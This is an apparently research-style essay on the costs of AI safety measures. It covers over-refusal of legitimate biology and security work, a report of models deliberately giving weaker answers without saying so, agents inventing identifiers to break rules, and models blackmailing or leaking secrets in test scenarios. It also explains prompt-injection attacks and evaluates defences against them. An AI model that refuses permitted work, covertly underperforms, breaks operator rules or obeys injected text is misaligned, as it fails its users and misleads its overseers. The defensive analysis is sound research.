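The two copies are the fairer comparison, because GPT-5 is a newer model in every respect. The safe-completion copy was much more helpful than the other and slightly safer. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. However, on malicious requests about illicit activity, an automated grader found the safe-completion copy slightly less safe than the other.

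Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from better refusals. The automated grader used a four-point scale on which a bare refusal scored 1 and a reply with safety information scored 2, so adding safety information to a refusal counts as an improvement. That probably accounts for much of the rise of more than a point on malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only for this kind of gain, making refusals more constructive without changing which requests are refused. That doesn't help the shop owner, whose request should have been answered.

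The copy trained with safe completions was more helpful than the copy trained to refuse. Both copies had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that safe completions make a model more helpful than one with no safety training.

### Biology and cybersecurity in 2026

General guidance is also of little use to a virologist who needs the exact protocol. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biological research prompts, though there were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused at most 0.6% across all risk levels. Those low rates aren't necessarily better, since they include borderline prompts. Low rates can also depend on how the prompts are framed. Amazon Nova Pro's rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% under a different framing of the same prompts.

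Refusals don't seem to depend much on how dangerous a task is either. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 that experts designed as threats. Depending on the model, agents refused 7 to 74% of the routine tasks and 1 to 62% of the threatening ones. When asked directly to do the work, they refused routine tasks more often than threatening ones. A single refusal rate can't show this, so SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* proposes a benchmark that tests whether a model both refuses dangerous requests and answers safe ones.

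Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the system as a whole gave a graded response. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but outside testers encountered them more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and that another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

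Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad filter by pointing out that good and bad uses can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a performance tax on biologists to avoid a time-to-deployment tax on all its users. Whether that was a good trade depends on the baseline, because a biologist who got Opus 4.8 was worse off than with an unfiltered Fable 5 but no worse off than before the release.

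In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to allow many more harmless uses, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, which affect the people with the most to lose. Anthropic concedes that this leaves the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

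More capable models can need stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which can interrupt more legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking than its predecessor. Its safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more readily than those on the less capable Opus 5. Such interruptions can drive customers away. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly for this reason (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-6 Astra. The public version reviews code for security flaws but doesn't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit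 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned before the release that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

Researchers complain most about interrupted work. In the OpenAI forum post *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a user describes being blocked from debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. Another user, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, left OpenAI's coding agent Codex running overnight before a deadline and found that it had stopped. These posts don't show how common the problem is, but even a low error rate can interrupt many long tasks. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly stopped by a filter, only 61% of 100-step tasks finish without an interruption.

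Some restrictions don't show up as refusals. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of measures that limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. A user who gets a deliberately weaker answer may assume the model can't do better, and a benchmark that counts refusals wouldn't detect the restriction.

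### Access for verified users

Verifying who is asking avoids the impossibility result of Mattsson and colleagues, because a developer can then help a pharmacologist without giving a stranger the same answer. Anthropic takes this approach with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it sells as two forms of the same model with identical weights. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted people and organisations. Life scientists can apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Since only the safeguards differ, running both forms on the same legitimate research tasks would measure how much the filters reduce performance and how much of that loss verification reverses.

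OpenAI began a similar pilot for security work in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Approved customers can use GPT-5.5 for defensive work and for authorised attacks on systems they are testing, but OpenAI keeps other safeguards in place, and approval doesn't automatically include access to its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained Astra so that it can refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

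Verification restores access only for users who can get verified. The forum user who complained about Codex believed that OpenAI's programme for biologists was limited to the United States, or at least hard for individuals to join. A company approved for security work may not be able to extend its access to customers, so a small firm that buys its security tools can remain restricted even when its supplier is approved. Large laboratories and security companies will probably regain most of the usefulness they lost to the filters, while students, independent researchers and people in countries outside the programmes will still face the restrictions.

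## Agents under attack: defences that cost and defences that restore performance

Strangers can attack an agent by writing to its user, even when the user's identity has been verified. An agent that summarises the week's emails has to read every message, and one may contain instructions meant for the agent, such as an order to forward private files. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

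Chatbots usually refuse dangerous questions, but refusing doesn't solve this problem because the user's request is legitimate. The agent has to finish the summary and ignore the stranger. A defence may therefore reduce performance by disrupting ordinary work, but it may also restore performance on tasks that an attack would have derailed.

### Three numbers and a break-even point

Researchers report three numbers for an agent. Benign utility is the share of tasks it completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of the user's tasks it completes during an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker achieves their goal. Most of the studies below use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack (workplace chat) accounts, and 949 attacked versions of them.

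Attack success rate and benign utility are not enough to judge a defence. An agent that never acts has an attack success rate of zero, and benign utility measures performance only when there is no attack. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called PromptGuard 2 with Google's Gemma model. Attack success fell from 39.5% to 16.1% and benign utility stayed at 84.5%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%, so the filter blocked many of the user's tasks as well as some attacks.

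The numbers can also move in opposite directions. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted malicious instructions into records of successful agent work and collected the model's responses. A stronger model then explained why the correct action was better than the mistaken ones, and the team fine-tuned the agent on these explanations and the correct actions. The table compares the resulting SR-Agent with the undefended Llama 3.1 8B and with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains the same model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow injected text.

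| Tasks | Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Undefended | 52.38% | 25.71% | 23.81% |
| Slack | SR-Agent | 33.33% | 28.57% | 0% |
| Slack | Meta-SecAlign | 28.57% | 20.00% | 2.86% |
| Banking | Undefended | 25.00% | 29.17% | 27.08% |
| Banking | SR-Agent | 43.75% | 36.11% | 5.56% |
| Banking | Meta-SecAlign | 25.00% | 25.00% | 1.39% |

On Slack, SR-Agent loses 19.05 points when nobody attacks and gains 2.86 when somebody does. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Let $c$ be the loss of benign utility, $g$ the gain in utility under attack, $s$ the fall in attack success, and $\lambda$ the harm of one successful attack, measured in lost tasks. If a share $q$ of episodes come under attack, the defence costs $(1-q)c$ and brings in $q(g+\lambda s)$. It pays when

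$$q > \frac{c}{c+g+\lambda s}.$$

If we count only completed tasks, $\lambda$ is zero and the threshold is 19.05 / (19.05 + 2.86), or about 87%. Hardly any agent will face attacks that often. If one successful attack does as much harm as ten lost tasks, the denominator grows by 238.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. If it does as much harm as a thousand lost tasks, as the theft of a customer database might, the threshold is below 0.1%.

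Meta-SecAlign lowered both utilities on Slack, so no attack frequency would justify using it on the basis of completed tasks alone. With $\lambda = 10$, it becomes worthwhile at an attack frequency of about 10%. SR-Agent raised both utilities on Banking, so it would be worth using even without attacks.

These results rest on few tasks. The percentages are consistent with 21 clean Slack tasks and 105 attacked runs, so the 19-point loss amounts to four tasks and the gain under attack to three runs. Without those three runs, the defence would never be worthwhile if judged only by completed tasks. The Banking gain is three tasks out of 16. The undefended agent did slightly better on Banking with an attack than without one, which is probably noise.

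SR-Agent completed nine more of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than the undefended Llama. But when Wang and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen3-8B, the agent completed nine fewer, and benign utility fell from 60.8% to 51.6%. A likely reason is that the training data consist of correct tool use. Llama could learn a lot from these examples because it initially completed only 28% of the tasks, while Qwen already had more skill that training could damage. The explanations also came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and training on text unlike a model's own seems to be a major cause of lost reasoning ability in safety training generally.

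This loss does not show in their headline trade-off score, which rose from 133.5 to 145.6 for Qwen. The score adds utility under attack to the share of attacks that fail, which amounts to assuming that every episode is attacked and that a successful attack does exactly as much harm as one failed task.

### Training that disables an agent

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports much larger losses from two older defences. StruQ trains a model to expect the request and the data in separate marked fields and to obey only the request. SecAlign, the forerunner of Meta-SecAlign, trains on pairs of answers, one of which obeys the injected instruction. Li and Zhao tested models with and without these defences on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and recorded each agent's first action.

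| Model | Valid action | Refusal | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% |

The defended Llama models therefore failed at the first step on 47% and 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the undefended one. The figures for Mistral 7B were almost the same. At the first step the agent has read only its instructions and the user's request, not any emails or web pages, so the training itself must have damaged the model's ability to use tools.

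The later steps are harder to interpret. Li and Zhao's completion and timeout rates always add up to 100%, so "completed" seems to mean that the agent stopped within ten steps, whether or not it had done the job. Llama with StruQ failed its first step on 77% of tasks and still "completed" 80%. SecAlign raised timeouts from 13% to 36% on Llama and from 50% to 99% on Mistral. Both increases are smaller than the headline comparison of 99% with 13%, which takes its two figures from different models.

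They also conclude that the defences made the models less secure. On 289 adversarial prompts, undefended Llama 3 refused 83%, the StruQ version 37% and the SecAlign version 27%. Both defended versions also refused harmless technical text far more often. However, the test counts refusals, and some of its prompts hide a malicious instruction inside an ordinary task. A model that ignored the instruction and finished the task would have done what it was trained to do but been counted as a failure.

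Meta-SecAlign failed at the first step on only 5% of tasks, below the 47–77% range, but it lowered both utilities on Slack. An agent that produces valid actions can still fail a task by giving up or choosing the wrong actions.

### Why other defences lose less

Three newer defences report small losses of benign utility, and they work in different ways.

DataFilter defends an agent without changing the agent's model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to delete injected instructions from retrieved text before the agent reads it. The filter also receives the user's request. An earlier version that didn't receive it stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including items on the user's own to-do list. The final version increased the cost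 of running GPT-4o by about 1% and the running time by 17.5%.

RAISED retrains the agent's model but uses the original model as the standard. The original invents tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for them. The copy in training then sees each task with or without the injection, and in both cases has to give the same next-word probabilities that the original gave without it. It minimises

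$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid h_i')\big),$$

where $q_i$ holds the original's probabilities for word $i$ on the clean text, $p$ holds the copy's, and $h_i'$ is the preceding text, clean or injected. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. On clean text the copy starts with no error, so the training gives it no reason to change its ordinary behaviour.

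The DataFilter figures are for the strongest of four standard attacks. SecAlign++ is the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, applied here to Gemma. The last column gives the share of episodes that must come under attack before the agent completes more tasks with the defence than without it.

| Defence and model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
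| DataFilter, GPT-4o | 81.4% → 79.4% | 45.8% → 72.4% | 42.5% → 0% | 7% |
| RAISED, Gemma 4 12B | 84.5% → 83.5% | 64.0% → 80.5% | 39.5% → 1.0% | 6% |
| SecAlign++, Gemma 4 12B | 84.5% → 77.3% | 64.0% → 74.8% | 39.5% → 1.1% | 40% |

With DataFilter, the agent completes two fewer tasks out of 97. Both DataFilter and RAISED restore most of the performance lost to attacks, so if about one episode in fifteen were attacked, even a user who didn't care about stolen data would want to use them.

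The third defence, PIPETTE, responds to the failures of ordinary adversarial training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first used standard methods to train models against automatically generated attacks. Training Llama 3.1 8B to copy recorded correct actions reduced its benign utility from 40% to about 16%, while reinforcement learning on its own attempts reduced it to between 26% and 30%. Qwen3-4B started at 62% and lost 8 to 12 points from copying, but only 1 to 7 from reinforcement learning.

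He and colleagues attribute part of the remaining performance loss to the reward. An agent that ignores the attacker but stops before finishing its task earns zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so it gets no credit for resisting. PIPETTE instead gives feedback on individual words, and it rewards the attack generator for finding new strategies rather than rewording old ones. For all four models they tested, they report benign utility close to that of the undefended version.

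The training method seems to explain much of the difference between these defences and the damaging ones. Dhouib and colleagues compared training methods on the same data, and theirs preserved more ability at similar levels of protection. Copying correct actions moved the model's predictions on harmless questions 44 times as far from the original as their method did, and training on preferred answers moved them 29 times as far. The data also mattered, since training on the model's own tasks preserved still more ability. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on legitimate instructions in a tool's output. In one password change, the undefended model retrieved the verification code with its tools and finished the task, while a model defended without such practice stopped to ask the user for the code.

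The loss in performance also depends on the model. SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's benign utility on AgentDojo by 7 points but did not lower that of Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA. Whether a loss appears can also depend on the test. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow instructions in outside material, SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's benign utility from 61.7% to 45.6%. On five other tool-use tests, Gemma did about as well with SecAlign++ as without it, or better.

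Comparisons between papers are less reliable than comparisons within them. Without defences, Llama 3.1 8B completed 28% of AgentDojo's clean tasks in the self-reflection study and 40% in the PIPETTE study. That 12-point gap, which must come from differences in set-up, is larger than most of the losses attributed to defences.

All the attack success rates in the table also come from fixed attacks, but a determined attacker can keep revising an attack until it works. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested a range of defences on Qwen3-4B and found that the average worst-case success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 100% against an undefended agent. PIPETTE held the success rate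 of adaptive attacks to between 0 and 10% on three models. Dhouib and colleagues considered only fixed attacks, so RAISED's 1% attack success rate may not hold against adaptive ones.

A weaker defence can still be worth using if it reduces performance only slightly. Suppose DataFilter stopped only 17 of every 100 attacks and rescued none of the user's tasks. If a successful attack did as much harm as failing ten tasks, DataFilter's benefit would still outweigh its two-point loss once about 1.2% of episodes came under attack.

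### Checking every action

A developer can also have a checker approve each action before the agent carries it out. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. There was no attacker, but the agent could break the company's rules, for instance by changing a booking before confirming the customer's identity. They compared an agent that acts directly with one in which the same model plans, chooses an action and then checks it. In a third version, the checker also received the written rules. After a rejection, the agent could revise its action and try again.

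Over 2,970 episodes with two open models, checking changed the share of completed tasks by less than four points in either direction. It also multiplied the text the models had to process by 2.0 to 2.8. For that price it bought little safety, since the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without breaking a rule never exceeded 5.3%. (That was still an improvement for the smaller model on airline tasks, which had managed 0.7% without a checker.)

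The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one case, a customer declined to give personal details, and the agent looked up an account under a made-up name. With the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, this kind of violation occurred in 93.7% of shop episodes. Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94% of that model's rule-breaking proposals on the same tasks. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the checker and the later audit tested for different things, which seems likely because a checker that only reads the proposed action can't easily tell where an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues propose an ordinary program that rejects any identifier missing from the records the agent has retrieved.

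*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, interprets the result as evidence that a blocked agent looks for another way around the check. It rates the finding's certainty as very low because nobody has replicated it. The results don't favour this interpretation, since GPT-OSS-20B broke rules in nearly all its successes even when there was no checker to get around.

Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in episodes where a rejection was the only error, compared with 21.3% in episodes with no errors. The study's low recovery rates therefore make rejections look more harmful than they were, since agents rarely recovered mainly because they rarely completed tasks in general. Stronger agents might benefit more from a checker, but they also complete more tasks that a checker could disrupt.

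### Limits outside the model

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao argue that training a model to refuse can't give it the information it needs to judge whether an action is harmful. A model can learn to withhold instructions for making a weapon because they are dangerous whoever reads them. But whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorised and who gave the order, and the command to delete contains neither fact. In their view, the alignment tax for agents is an artefact of scoring, because if a test records only whether the agent refused or complied, an agent can look more resistant to attack only by doing less work.

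They propose enforcing limits when the model acts, rather than changing its training. A separate program would keep a record of what the user has authorised and check each proposed action against it, then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. Since this program provides the protection, developers could drop the defensive training and recover the ability that training had destroyed.

Li and Zhao are right that scores, including the three standard ones, can fail to show when an agent exceeds its authority. They cite tests with no attacker in which agents used only the authority they needed on under 15% of requests. One reason is that broad tools are easier to call. For example, an agent can call a tool that acts on a whole account without naming a folder.

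The claim that the tax is an artefact is much weaker. Benign utility on AgentDojo and AgentDyn measures whether the agent did the task, with no credit for refusing, and SecAlign++ still lowered Gemma's score on AgentDyn by 16 points. An agent that can't produce a valid first action has lost a real ability, however it is scored. RAISED and PIPETTE also count against the claim that training can't work. The agent's software can mark the text that came from a tool, so nobody has to identify the attack in advance.

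The evidence that defensive training makes agents less secure has the problem already described. Li and Zhao write that a defended model deleted an account, and did so in 78% of such attacks. That figure matches the share of disguised requests that the StruQ version of Llama did not refuse in *The Autonomy Tax*, but a model can fail to refuse a request without carrying it out.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of the proposed remedy because it already enforces limits outside the model. It plans from the user's request alone, stores retrieved text in variables that the planning model can't read, and uses a separate program to check each action against a security policy. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o with those of an undefended agent. Attack success fell from 57.7% to zero and utility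 under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.5%, but utility without an attack fell from 83.0% to 53.6%.

Counting only completed tasks, CaMeL does better than an undefended agent only if at least about 87% of episodes are attacked. If a successful attack is counted as being as bad as losing ten completed tasks, that threshold falls to about 5%. The comparison is rough, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results. Still, CaMeL's 29-point loss shows that enforcing limits outside the model doesn't by itself restore capability. This approach would restore a great deal of capability to an agent that StruQ had disabled, but Li and Zhao's argument requires it to compare well with an undefended agent too.

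The loss occurs because some legitimate tasks require the agent to take instructions from what it reads. If a user asks an agent to do everything on the list a colleague emailed, the agent can't make a complete plan before opening the email. Li and Zhao's list of unsolved problems includes how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how many false blocks are acceptable.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, that such comparisons use an unfair baseline. The comparisons counted a defended agent's task only if the agent finished it without human help, but the undefended agent could take any action, which is safe only if a person approves each risky step. Many real products ask for approval before consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals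 each design needs and how many tasks it completes with none.

The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The other agents label data as trusted or untrusted and ask only when an action would violate the security policy. FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planning model until the agent chooses to read it. Prudentia, the team's own design, also tells the agent what the policy is, so that it can plan with the policy in mind.

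| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals used on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| With labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

When allowed as many approvals as they needed, the first three designs completed similar shares of the tasks. Measured by the tasks an agent completes unsupervised, enforcing limits more than doubles performance. This benefits a company that would otherwise require approvals. The larger loss seen with CaMeL applies to a user who already lets an undefended agent act without asking, because adding limits saves that user no approvals.

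The results also depend on people approving the right actions. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests lead people to click without reading, which is a reason to request approval less often. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a whole document instead of each action based on it, so an email with ten errands needs one approval instead of ten. But the agent will then treat everything in that email as trusted, including any instruction the user failed to notice.

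## Whether safer released models are also more capable

In the experiments so far, researchers changed a system and measured the effect. Other studies score many released models on capability and safety and compute the correlation between the two. Most use a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two tests. It is +1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

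### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU. They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that spreads the models furthest apart. This sum captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then correlated these scores with results on a range of safety tests, scored so that higher always means safer.

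| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | +0.89 |
| Judging everyday moral questions (ETHICS) | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly (MT-Bench) | +0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | +0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
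| Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with capability. They call presenting a capability gain as safety progress "safetywashing". For example, a company could train a larger model, do no new safety work, and announce its better TruthfulQA score as safety progress. The researchers recommend that designers of safety tests report how closely scores correlate with capability, and that developers claim progress only when safety has improved more than capability alone would explain.

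Some of these results are close to true by definition. QuALITY, which researchers use in experiments on supervising advanced AI, is a reading test, so models that read better score higher. Similarly, a model that knows more biology will look less safe on WMDP. The correlations for three kinds of jailbreak, between −0.28 and −0.43, are also uncertain, because with 26 models chance alone often produces values up to about 0.39 in either direction.

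Calibration shows how much depends on the choice of score. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better. The second part rewards accuracy, so across chat models the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. Calibration error measured by itself had a correlation of only 0.20.

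### Does improvement through capability count?

One could reply that a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer, whatever made it so, and Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They expect safety properties that follow capability to improve in later models anyway, so they conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that capability gains won't solve. Their companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, goes further and describes the ideal as training that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability. Both sides can therefore welcome the improvement, and they disagree mostly about what deserves credit for it.

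I think the reply is right about properties but wrong about some tests. Some researchers have used GPQA to study supervision, but a higher score means that a model knows more science, not that people can supervise it better. Growth in capability can also raise total risk while improving truthfulness, because it brings more knowledge of weapons.

A high correlation between safety and capability across released models is weaker evidence about the alignment tax than it seems. If a larger model gets a better TruthfulQA score without any safety intervention, the result doesn't show how much an intervention would reduce capability.

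A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the change. If ten models refuse between 99.0% and 99.9% of dangerous requests, in exact order of capability, the correlation is +1 even though the more capable models make people hardly any safer. A reader of the post suggested reporting both how much a safety score varies across models and how it correlates with capability.

These correlations can also change. According to the post, TruthfulQA scores correlated less with capability among weaker models, and sycophancy's correlation might later change in the same way. The strongest models in the 2024 study included Llama 3 70B, which is far behind current models.

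### Newer models and other tests

Later comparisons have found no consistent relationship. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but it compared only nine models.

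A correlation measured on only a few models can easily be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

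They also compared a capability score, based on MMLU and GPQA, with how models behaved as agents. More capable models completed more customer service tasks (+0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Models may also become harder to oversee as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

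Safety is hard to treat as a single quantity because scores on different safety tests correlate only weakly. As background to their experiment on training for beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is higher than chance would predict, since 95% of random reshufflings gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029. Even some tests of the same behaviour, such as two tests of reward hacking, did not correlate strongly.

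The strongest common component explained 28.2% of the variation in these alignment scores. Random scores for so few models would give 15 to 21%, so the tests have only a modest amount in common. The capability component in the 2024 study explained 71%. The two studies used different models and tests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that capability is much closer to a single quantity than alignment is.

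When the OpenAI team removed the part of each alignment score that capability could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.107 to 0.063. Capability therefore accounts for some of the agreement. But this doesn't show whether capability helps or harms safety, because two tests will agree whether capability raises both scores or lowers both.

Safety, as measured by the team's own test of beneficial traits, improved from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although corrigibility remained a weak point. OpenAI changed many things between these models, including the safety training, so the trend doesn't show which changes caused the improvement.

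### Reasoning models

Reasoning is a useful case because some models can answer with or without it. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and scored each by the attack that worked best against it. The three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer.

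The ranking is poor evidence for that, because other reasoning models were among the most vulnerable and two of the three safest models came from the same developer. Size didn't explain the ranking either, since larger models were more vulnerable in most families but safer in Google's Gemma family.

The study's evidence on distillation (fine-tuning a model on reasoning written by a stronger one) is closer to a before-and-after test. After DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B this way, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. This fits the earlier result for s1.1-32B, which gave far more harmful answers after its reasoning training. In both cases, training meant to improve capability reduced safety, which is a different trade-off from losing capability through safety training.

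Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids the differences between developers. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and GLM 4.6. Both models refused more than 99% of dangerous requests when not under attack, with reasoning on or off. Under three attacks that disguised the request, reasoning lowered Qwen's refusal rate by 35, 12.5 and 6 percentage points, and GLM's by 25, 6 and 18.

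Wu and colleagues blame long reasoning for drawing the model's attention away from the original request. Their remedy is to repeat the request after the reasoning. On the attack that lowered Qwen's score by 35 points, this recovered only 7 of those points, so either the remedy is weak or diluted attention is a small part of the problem.

They also found that reasoning helped Qwen3-14B less on competition mathematics problems wrapped in an irrelevant story than on the plain problems. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28.8% to 32.9% on the wrapped problems and from 31.7% to 49.2% on the plain ones. They call this an "alignment collapse", but the label is misleading because reasoning still improved accuracy on the wrapped problems.

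The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest:

- **Disguised requests.** Li and colleagues also found that reasoning made Qwen3 models less safe against many of these. It helped the GPT-OSS models and GLM-4.5-Air, so the result for GLM differs between the studies, which used different versions and attacks.
- **Tampering with the reply.** Reasoning helped most here, and Wu and colleagues didn't test it. On one set of requests, the strongest such attack never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B with full reasoning but succeeded 35.2% of the time with fast answers.
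- **What counts as unsafe.** Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful. For four models on one set of requests, the unsafe share was 16.3% with reasoning and 9.3% without. Counting only the final answers, it was 10.8% with reasoning.

Reasoning probably gives a model a chance both to notice that something is wrong and to work out a disguised request and answer it. Which happens more often seems to depend on the model's training and the attack.

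### What else differs between released models

Even a strong correlation across models can't show how safety training affects capability, because developers with more money can afford larger models, better data and more safety work. Newer models also benefit from advances in all three.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten frontier models in ten languages, shows how much differences between models and between languages can affect the correlation between capability and safety. Across the 100 model-language combinations, higher MMLU accuracy was correlated with fewer successful attacks (−0.47). But some models are better at everything, and all of them may be better in some languages. After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so models had little or no tendency to be safer in the languages where they were unusually capable.

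The opposite can also happen, where individual developers show clear patterns that cancel out when combined. The table uses Wang and colleagues' published results on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. A safety score of 1 means the agent completed none of it.

| Developer | Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 0.31 |
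| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano | 50.3% | 0.42 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 53.6% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 mini | 65.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 77.2% | 0.77 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 0.89 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 0.39 |

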